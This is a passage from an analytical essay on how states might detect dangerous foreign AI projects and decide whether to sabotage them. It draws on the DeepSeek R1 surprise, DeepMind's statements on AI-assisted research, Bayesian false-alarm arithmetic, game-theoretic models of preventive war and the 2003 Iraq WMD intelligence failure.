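Americans had held very different views of their lead over China. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, put it at two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He changed his mind before R1 came out. That November, The Harvard Crimson (2024) quoted him as saying that Chinese developers seemed to have assembled enough chips "to pull it off". In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said his estimate had been wrong and that new Chinese models rivaled the best American ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior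 officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was only four to six months ahead.

Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said R1 surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. DeepSeek had hidden very little, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. The intelligence agencies may have known more than they could say publicly, but The Cipher Brief infers that they had not studied the company closely enough to give a warning. Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution called the episode a near miss.

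If OpenAI's estimate referred to released products, it was roughly right. The company had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, about four months before R1. In that case, officials were shocked because they had expected a longer lead or had not imagined that catching up could be so cheap.

People soon disputed how cheap R1 had been to develop. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and said that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many people took that figure for the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek also said that it had used only H800 and H20 chips, weaker chips designed to comply with American export rules. Oxford Analytica noted that some technology executives didn't believe this. The Japan Times (2025) reported that a senior US official said in June 2025 that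 DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. By then many in Washington suspected that the company's abilities had been exaggerated and relied heavily on American technology.

The Cipher Brief reported that Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* credits DeepSeek with using its chips efficiently, but says the company still needed very advanced ones and got them through gaps and delays in the export controls.

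The officials who were surprised had underestimated DeepSeek, and some observers may then have overestimated what it had achieved with so little. The explanation for DeepSeek's success matters to a state considering sabotage. If better algorithms were responsible, counting chips and buildings will miss some dangerous projects, and a frightened government might suspect every medium-sized data center. If DeepSeek had a hidden supply of chips, counting is still a sensible method, but the counts were incomplete. If R1 owed much to copying, it was weaker evidence that DeepSeek could overtake the Americans. A government that had to decide in February 2025 could not have known which explanation was true, and people were still arguing in June.

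### How far China's laboratories trail

Estimates have not converged much since then. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

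Other estimates give the gap in months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports Mozilla's figure for models with public weights. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Nobody can convert a percentage on a set of tests into months with much precision, and the ranking depends on the choice of tests. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies keep private. Four to nine months is a fair summary of the recent estimates in months, but it warrants low confidence. A secret project in either country could make it badly wrong.

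The gap may also be a poor guide to what China could do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the abilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. A laboratory that stays four months behind by copying its rival may need more than four months to overtake it.

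It is also not clear that China shares Silicon Valley's goal of building AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so. An American analyst who assumes that the goal is the same will probably misread data centers meant for something else as a bid for superintelligence.

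### Google DeepMind and the recursion red line

Two statements from Google DeepMind in late 2026 show how hard it would be to enforce a red line against intelligence recursion. In October the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

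Suppose a Chinese analyst has to decide whether DeepMind has crossed the line. Read literally, neither statement means that it has. The line in the MAIM proposal is research by fully autonomous AI systems, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps to build its successors, which can happen with people in charge throughout. The two statements could also both be true, since AI's help might have kept progress steady while further gains became harder to find.

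A suspicious analyst could read the report and the interview differently. DeepMind had reasons to play down its automation in the October report, which regulators and foreign governments would read, and Kavukcuoglu may have been more candid in the interview. But he could just as easily have exaggerated in the interview, because investors and recruits like to hear that a company's AI is improving itself.

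The analyst can weigh each statement by comparing how likely DeepMind would be to make it if a recursion were under way and if one were not. A proud executive would probably praise the company's AI in both cases, so the November remark should hardly change the analyst's mind. The October figure is slightly better evidence. A company with something to hide might publish a reassuring number, but this one was specific and many employees could have contradicted it. The analyst should probably report with low confidence that DeepMind has not crossed the line, and add that AI is doing a large share of the work.

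Even if the 88 percent figure is accurate, it measures code changes rather than research decisions. The other 12 percent might be trivial corrections, and a person who "contributed" to a change might only have glanced at it. A small team could also hand all of its research over to AI systems without changing the laboratory's average much.

An analyst would learn more from a series of such figures than from any one of them. A fall from 88 to 50 percent within a year would justify a much closer look, but would not show whether people still directed the research. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event, and the same could easily be true of a recursion. But DeepMind has no obligation to keep publishing the number, and it has a good reason to stop if a low figure might invite sabotage.

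## How often an alarm would be false: a worked example

The analyst weighing Google DeepMind's statements compared how likely each one would be with and without a recursion under way. To turn that comparison into a probability, the analyst also needs the base rate, meaning how common recursions are. If recursions are rare, most alarms will be false even when the evidence is good. Nobody knows the real figures, so the numbers here are illustrative.

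### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose an intelligence agency reviews 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 20 (2 percent) are dangerous. It flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. That gives 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 15.5 percent of the 116 alarms are correct.

The chance that an alarm means a dangerous project can be much lower than the chance that a dangerous project sets off an alarm. Many people confuse the two and would guess that the first is near 90 percent. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on software that detects AI-written text, gives a similar example with 10,000 student essays. If AI wrote 1 percent of them, and the detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, only about 16 percent of the flagged essays are by AI. If AI wrote half the essays, the figure for the same detector is 95 percent.

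The alarm is still informative. Dangerous projects set it off nine times as often as harmless ones (90 percent against 10), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 49 by nine gives 9 to 49, which is 15.5 percent again. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.5% |
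| Detection rate rises from 90% to 100% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% | 65% |
| Base rate falls from 2% to 0.5% | 4% |
| Base rate rises from 2% to 20% | 69% |

Cutting false alarms would make an alarm much more reliable, but catching every dangerous project would barely change its reliability. The base rate matters as much as the false alarm rate, and it is the hardest number to estimate because there is no record of past recursions to count. It would be tiny among all large data centers but could be well above 2 percent among the few leading laboratories, where it will probably rise as they automate more of their research.

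The power-meter detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would do much better than this agency. If 2 percent of the sites that claimed only to serve customers were secretly training models, about 95 percent of the detector's alarms would be correct at its daily error rates, even with the best-hidden runs. But a correct alarm would show only that a site was training a model, and most secret training runs might be harmless.

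### When a state would strike

Let q be the probability that a threat is real, B the net gain from stopping a real threat, and C the cost of hitting a harmless project. Compared with doing nothing, a strike gains B with probability q and loses C with probability 1 − q. It is worthwhile on average if qB > (1 − q)C, which rearranges to

q > C/(B + C).

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent, so a state following the rule would strike on an alarm with a 15.5 percent chance of being true. If it struck on all 116 alarms, it would wreck 98 harmless projects. Measured in units of C, it would gain 18 × 9 = 162 and lose 98, a net gain of 64 by its own accounting. That accounting leaves out any harm to the victims that the state doesn't care about.

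The rule is very sensitive to B, which is mostly a guess about how bad it would be to lose to a rival's superintelligence. A state that put B at 99 times C would have a threshold of 1 percent. Since that threshold is below the base rate, the state would attack every project without waiting for an alarm.

B is smaller if the strike might fail. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons. If a strike had only an even chance of working, and failure did no extra harm, B would fall to 4.5 times C and the threshold would rise to about 18 percent. The state would then ignore a single alarm. Reassurance can have the same effect. Patell and Guest suggest that making adversaries more confident that the United States would not trample them, even with AI that made this easy, might keep them from preventive war.

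Retaliation raises the threshold faster, because the striker suffers it whether or not the threat was real. If R is the harm from retaliation, it adds R to C and subtracts R from B, so the threshold becomes (C + R)/(B + C). Retaliation as harmful as the original mistake would double the threshold to 20 percent. At four times that harm the threshold would be 50 percent, and at nine times no evidence would justify a strike. Covert sabotage is tempting partly because the saboteur hopes nobody will know whom to punish, so a state might carry it out on evidence too weak to justify a missile strike.

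### Repeated alarms and dependent sources

A state that watches a rival for long enough will almost certainly raise a false alarm. Suppose it reviews a harmless rival 20 times, roughly once a month, and each review independently has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. To keep that chance to 10 percent, the state would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent per review.

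It should also count the reviews that find nothing. In this example, one clean review exactly cancels one alarm and returns the probability to 2 percent. A single alarm among 20 reviews would then mean very little, provided the project had stayed the same. But AI projects change quickly, so a clean review from last year may be almost no evidence about the project today.

Kimpson and colleagues deal with repeated testing by keeping a running tally of the evidence, which limits the total chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts. This makes detection slower. Their method caught 44 percent of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 75 percent within six hours.

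A second source helps much more if it is independent. If it is as accurate as the first, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alarms but only about 10 of the 98 false ones, so a second report of a threat would raise the probability that the threat is real from 15.5 to about 62 percent. A report that repeats the first source's claim would not raise the probability at all, because it would repeat any error the source made. It can still look like confirmation, especially when the reports reach officials through different agencies. The informant code-named Curveball illustrated this danger before the 2003 Iraq war.

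Many sources are partly dependent. A satellite analyst and a customs investigator might work separately but both become suspicious because a company smuggled chips for its chatbot. If the second source confirmed 95 percent of the correct alarms and half of the false ones, the probability that the alarm was correct would rise only to about 26 percent. Repeated readings from one meter can also be dependent. The running tally assumes that false alarms occur independently, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that a persistent background signal at a real facility could make them cluster over weeks.

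### The value of waiting

A state may do better to wait for a second source before it strikes. If it struck after each of the 116 alarms, it would gain 64C. If it struck only when an independent second source agreed, it would hit about 16 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones, and gain about 136C. By waiting, it would avoid 88 mistaken strikes but miss about two real threats.

This assumes that the dangerous projects can still be stopped after the wait. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless a dangerous project has at least a 49 percent chance of becoming impossible to stop in the meantime. That threshold is surprisingly high, given how often people cite urgency as a reason to act on weak evidence. But the state with B at 99 times C would gain nothing by waiting, because it would strike even if the second source found nothing.

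Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more pessimistic argument about the race to deploy AGI. In standard investment theory, the more damage a mistake would do, the more valuable it is to wait before an irreversible step. Tan argues that in the AGI race the value of waiting falls to roughly zero, because the loser gets almost nothing and a disaster caused by the winner's AGI would ruin both sides. Since each side would suffer the disaster whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect the decision whether to wait.

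The argument applies only partly to sabotage. A winner-takes-all race does make B very large. But a state that holds back avoids the harm its own mistaken strike would do, so that harm still belongs in the calculation. Waiting loses most of its value only if the rival might finish very soon, or if B is so large that no plausible report would change the decision.

### When each state fears the other's mistake

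In the calculations so far, the rival does nothing unless someone attacks it. But it also has an intelligence agency that makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the rival will attack first, and L the loss that a state could avoid by striking before it does. The threshold for striking falls to

(C − pL)/(B + C).

With B still nine times C and L twice C, a p of 25 percent lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 5. A p of 50 percent lowers it to zero, so the state would strike even with no evidence of a dangerous project. When one state's threshold falls, the other has a reason to raise its estimate of p, as in Arnold's spiral.

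The result depends almost entirely on L, which could be close to zero if the rival can still retaliate after losing a data center. The spiral would be much stronger if the rival also ran its cyberattacks from those data centers.

### Secret arming and strikes without proof

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state that can invest in weapons and an adversary that can attack to stop it. If the adversary can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters the state from investing and there is peace. If the investment may go unseen, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present the result as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

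A simplified version shows how this happens. Let x be the probability that the target is arming, and s the probability that the adversary finds proof if it is. If the adversary finds none, the probability that the target is arming anyway is

q = x(1 − s)/(1 − xs).

If q were below the strike threshold, the adversary would never attack without proof, and the target would have more reason to arm. If q were above it, the adversary would always attack, and arming would be pointless. The outcome is stable only when q equals the threshold and the adversary attacks some of the time. With a threshold of 10 percent, nine out of ten attacks made without proof would hit a target that was not arming. A larger B would lower the threshold and raise that share.

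The result assumes that the target can avoid suspicion by not investing and that the attack would work. The first assumption is doubtful for AI, because companies build data centers to make money and would want to build them even if no government sought a military advantage. AI progress therefore looks partly like ordinary economic growth. Debs and Monteiro note that scholars have considered such growth enough to cause preventive war when it shifts power quickly. In that case, better visibility alone might not bring peace.

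*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives some reason for optimism. Most models of preventive war assume that states know how much power is about to shift. In this paper's model, states must estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and war is less common than the usual models predict. States don't know how much power AI will bring either, but if AI's abilities jump suddenly, estimates based on the past could be badly wrong.

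### Deliberate ambiguity

A state may also choose to leave its rivals unsure of its capabilities. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can invest in advanced weapons and refuse inspections, and a big power that may attack it. The big power may be a hawk that always wants to attack, a dove that never does, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

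Suppose an opportunist gains 2 by attacking a small power that is unarmed, loses 8 by attacking one that is armed and loses 3 by leaving an armed one alone. It will attack if the chance that the small power is armed is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. If inspections always revealed whether the small power was armed, the opportunist would attack whenever it was not, so the small power would always try to arm. Ambiguity gives the small power some protection without weapons, which can make it less likely to invest in them. In some versions of the game, this leaves even the big power better off, although opportunists sometimes attack a small power that turns out to be armed.

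The opportunist in their model attacks when the probability of a weapon is low, but a state considering sabotage attacks when the probability of a dangerous project is high. Ambiguity therefore protects the small power in the model but would endanger the owner of a harmless AI project.

The difference comes from Baliga and Sjöström's assumption that a secret weapon is ready to use in self-defense, whereas a half-trained AI model can't defend anyone. They note that a state partway through a weapons program may be vulnerable to attack, but leave that case to later work. Ambiguity might start to protect a state once its rivals suspect that its AI is finished and could help it retaliate.

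They also assume perfect inspectors, which nobody has for AI. Even with perfect inspectors, inspections are dangerous in their model because the big power can't commit to not attacking a state it finds unarmed. An AI project's owner could similarly worry about showing inspectors where its chips are. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman later built a model of arms control around this kind of problem.

### Sabotage without an alarm

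States might sabotage each other even without mistaken intelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, begins with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Both would be better off if they cooperated, which would bring the most economic growth.

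Invented payoffs show why. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A state then earns more by sabotaging whatever its rival does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival sabotages. Neither state needs to know whether the other's project is dangerous. In the strike rule, C is negative because a state gains by hitting a harmless project.

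Root finds that AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make matters worse. The effect of repeated play is a little surprising, since fear of later punishment supports cooperation in many repeated games. That fear might be weak if one side could get too far ahead to be punished. Root also finds that growing risks to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

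*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly finds that cooperation between states choosing how fast to develop AGI becomes more stable when the perceived dangers outweigh the advantage of being first. But the states in its model have the same information and cannot sabotage each other, so false alarms cannot occur.

Root's starting result holds only if a state does better by sabotaging its rival even when the rival holds back. That might not be true for AI if retaliation would do serious harm or if the two economies depended heavily on each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it trusts the other to cooperate.

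In a trust dilemma over sabotage, each state might get 4 if both hold back and 3 if it alone sabotages, with the other payoffs unchanged. A state then does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will sabotage is below 50 percent. A rival that acted on any alarm in 20 reviews would have an 88 percent chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, so even a state that preferred peace would do better to sabotage. If the rival acted only when two independent sources both raised an alarm in the same review, the chance would be about 18 percent, and the state would do better to hold back.

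## Iraq in 2003: how a wrong estimate came to be believed

Waiting for a second, independent source prevents mistaken attacks only if analysts can tell whether that source is independent. Analysts often failed to check this before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had active programs for weapons of mass destruction (WMD). They believed that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had not tried to revive its nuclear program since. The WMD Commission, a panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, read the agencies' files and published a detailed account of the error, its *Case Study* of Iraq,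 in March 2005.

### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, US agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program to build one. After the war they learned of a program far larger than any intelligence service had estimated. Iraq had made the work secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and it was pursuing several methods of enriching uranium. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes a last-minute effort, begun after the invasion of Kuwait, to build a bomb within six months.

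The agencies had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had made 30,165 liters.

Analysts had now been badly wrong twice, both times by missing something real. Those misses were evidence that the agencies often failed to detect Iraqi programs, so analysts reasonably concluded that a lack of evidence proved little about Iraq. But the misses didn't make an ambiguous purchase stronger evidence that Iraq had a weapons program.

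For some years, analysts were fairly careful in their estimates of Iraq's nuclear program. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and admitted that they didn't know whether that period had begun. When UN inspectors left in December 1998, analysts thought Iraq had a chance to resume the work, but as late as December 2000 they saw no major steps toward doing so. By 2002, according to the council that oversees National Intelligence Estimates, they feared being surprised again as they had been in 1991.

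### An estimate in three weeks

On September 9, 2002, Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons within three weeks, though such estimates usually take several months. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, notes that the agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and that Congress was already debating military action. The drafters settled their differences in a single long meeting. They later said that the hurry probably hadn't changed the main judgments, but that because of it the government's nuclear experts didn't meet separately to discuss the most disputed piece of evidence.

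In the resulting National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Most of them had moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear program, and they expected it to have a bomb by 2007 to 2009, or sooner if it got fissile material from abroad. Yet the agencies wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs.

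The CIA released a public paper in the same month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), that sounded more certain. The secret version began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programs, while the public one began "Iraq has continued". The agencies' judgment that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts became a flat statement that Baghdad "hides large portions" of them. The public paper's opening also omitted the sentence about lacking specific information and a mention of the State Department's dissent. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words that the public paper left out and that the White House released only in July 2003.

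According to the WMD Commission, some of this came from muddled drafting. In May, before anyone had begun the secret estimate, the White House asked for a public paper. The drafters worked on the two documents separately and dropped phrases such as "we assess" while trying to make them match.

### The aluminum tubes

According to a later New York Times investigation, the agencies still agreed at the start of 2001 that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear program. In March they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a very strong aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The CIA became more confident because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, thought it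 very unlikely that the tubes were for rockets.

The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its analysts thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for Iraq's 81-millimeter artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted their view, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had reached much the same conclusion.

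Officials could have settled much of this by checking rocket specifications. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same alloy as those in the rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army center's two main rocket analysts didn't know those dimensions, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA rejected the idea in September 2002, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

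The tubes were a poor choice for centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they could be used to enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built with them to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever operated that many. The agencies treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 a tube, even without the strict tolerances that Iraq wanted.

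All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. They should instead have compared how likely Iraq was to buy these tubes for centrifuges with how likely it was to buy them for rockets. A country secretly building centrifuges might have settled for these tubes, but one that only wanted more of its existing rockets would have ordered almost exactly these. The purchase should therefore have raised the probability of a nuclear program very little, and may even have lowered it. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story, which left little Iraq could say to change their minds.

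The ISG found that the tubes were for rockets, though it noticed some oddities, including that Iraq had asked for stricter tolerances than its rockets seemed to need. One reason was that engineers who feared their demanding boss had to fix the rockets' poor accuracy quickly, and tightening the specifications was easier than finding the cause. To an outsider, the strict specifications looked like those of a nuclear program. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets.

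### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One included what was described as the exact text of a July 2000 contract for 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if there had been one. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop. His account gave some support both to people who believed the reports and to people who doubted them.

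Most agencies gave the Niger reports little weight, and the drafters left them out of the estimate's main judgments. The State Department's analysts called the claims "highly dubious". In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers from the supposed deal, and the State Department's analysts soon warned the other agencies that they doubted the papers. The CIA's weapons analysts didn't obtain copies for several months and kept telling officials about the uranium reports. In his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, President Bush cited the British government as he said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

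When the IAEA received the papers, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. They contained misspelled words, wrong titles and fake signatures, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April, after the invasion. The ISG found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991, and it found a document showing that the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had refused an offer of uranium in 2001 because of the sanctions. Lord Butler's 2004 review, however, judged the British claim well founded, since it had relied on intelligence other than the forgeries.

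Only the State Department dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but a count of agencies would not have shown that the majority disagreed about the evidence. The Energy Department, the most expert agency on the tubes, rejected them as evidence but still agreed with the judgment, partly because of the Niger uranium reports. The other agencies in the majority relied on the tubes, which were the main evidence for the judgment, and gave the uranium little weight.

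### Curveball's mobile laboratories

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from him about mobile factories for biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. The DIA's collectors passed on his claims without checking whether he was honest, because they thought checking was the analysts' job.

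Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons. Largely because of Curveball, the 2002 NIE said with high confidence that it did. His story was detailed and technically workable, and it explained why inspectors had found nothing. Three other people seemed to confirm it, with one report each. But the DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator. It did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another took back his story in October 2003.

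Doubts about Curveball himself had begun in May 2000, when an American official met him once. Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that the wall was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to fool the satellites.

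A more serious warning came that autumn. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked officially. In December one of the division chief's subordinates argued against relying on Curveball, but an analyst who knew Curveball's reports well won the argument. The written summary of their meeting played down the doubts. The division chief says he later warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet. McLaughlin didn't remember any such warning, and Tenet denied receiving one. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, without having heard about the problems.

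After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program started there. He claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but he was abroad that year. American and allied forces found two suspicious trailers, which turned out to be for making hydrogen. The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, decided he had invented his story, and withdrew his reports. It thought he had probably wanted permanent asylum.

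Curveball's influence extended beyond biological weapons. One CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological ones. A reader of the estimate would have seen two separate judgments and might not have guessed that one unreliable source had strengthened both.

The main evidence for renewed chemical weapons production was satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used the same type of truck to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and from March 2002 analysts saw more and more of them. But the United States expanded its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites that same month, and the Commission concluded that the apparent surge may have come from taking more pictures. Later study showed that the activity at one key site was ordinary maintenance and supply work. An agency could easily make the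 same mistake with data centers if it doubled its coverage of a rival's sites and mistook the extra sightings of construction for an increase in building.

### Why a disarmed Iraq looked guilty

Iraq did a great deal to deserve suspicion. It had used chemical weapons against Iran, lied to inspectors after the Gulf War and blocked their access to buildings. In 1991, when inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected, Saddam ordered the secret destruction of much of what he was hiding, and his officials kept no records that could prove the destruction. The head of the Iraq Survey Group thought only six or seven senior people knew of his decision to halt the programs.

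After Kamil's defection in 1995, Iraq gave inspectors a huge collection of documents, which it had moved to Kamil's chicken farm so it could blame him for hiding them. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly's chapter on Iraq, cites a later CIA study that called the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, the new information made Western governments think Iraq was even better at deception than they had realized.

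Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had no good option. UN sanctions were supposed to end once Iraq had disarmed, but revealing more about its past programs made other governments more suspicious and the sanctions less likely to end. Continuing to deny everything would also keep the sanctions in place. The leadership had trouble controlling its own officials, too. Braut-Hegghammer describes disputes inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose, and subordinates who feared angering Saddam even when they had permission to reveal something. Inspectors could easily mistake the resulting confusion for a deliberate plan.

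The ISG gave another reason for the ambiguity. It concluded that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but didn't want to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction, because he also wanted Iran to believe that he still had them. If so, he was practicing the deliberate ambiguity that Baliga and Sjöström modeled, and it failed because he faced a power willing to attack a state it thought was arming.

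Pauly disagrees. He studied captured records, including recordings of Saddam's private meetings, and found no new evidence of a bluff aimed at Iran. In his account, Saddam feared that every admission would bring more punishment, so he usually admitted only what he thought his enemies already knew. By 1998 Saddam believed that sanctions would continue whatever he did. He had some reason to, since Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on WMD. In 1998, shortly before he stopped cooperating with inspectors, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw".

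The private recordings are strong evidence that fear of punishment mattered, but they don't rule out a bluff, and Saddam could have had both motives at different times. The motive matters for prevention because a bluffing government wants its rivals to stay uncertain, whereas a frightened one might disclose more if it believed disclosure would bring relief.

Even Iraq's generals were misled. Saddam told his senior commanders only in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and some still didn't believe him in March 2003. A spy among those generals might well have reported, in good faith, that Iraq had chemical weapons. Better access to people therefore doesn't fully prevent this sort of error.

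### What the inspectors found

Under threat of war, Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led the UN teams looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. His inspectors found missiles that could fly about 30 kilometers beyond the permitted 150 and began having them dismantled. They did not find the chemical and biological stocks described in the estimate. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

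Officials who expected inspectors to miss hidden weapons could treat the failure to find any as uninformative. Suppose someone was 90 percent sure in November that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought four months of inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding them if they existed. Finding nothing should have lowered that person's estimate to about 73 percent. If the person had given the inspectors only a 10 percent chance, the estimate would have fallen only to about 89 percent. Many officials held a view close to the second. The CIA had told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden", and Cheney argued that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did.

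But besides searching and finding nothing, the inspectors had tested some of the evidence. If the tubes were for rockets and the Niger papers were fake, there was much less reason to abandon the December 2000 view that Iraq had taken no major steps toward a bomb. A government that wanted to know whether Iraq was building one should have asked for a new estimate at that point. Instead, the CIA kept defending its view of the tubes.

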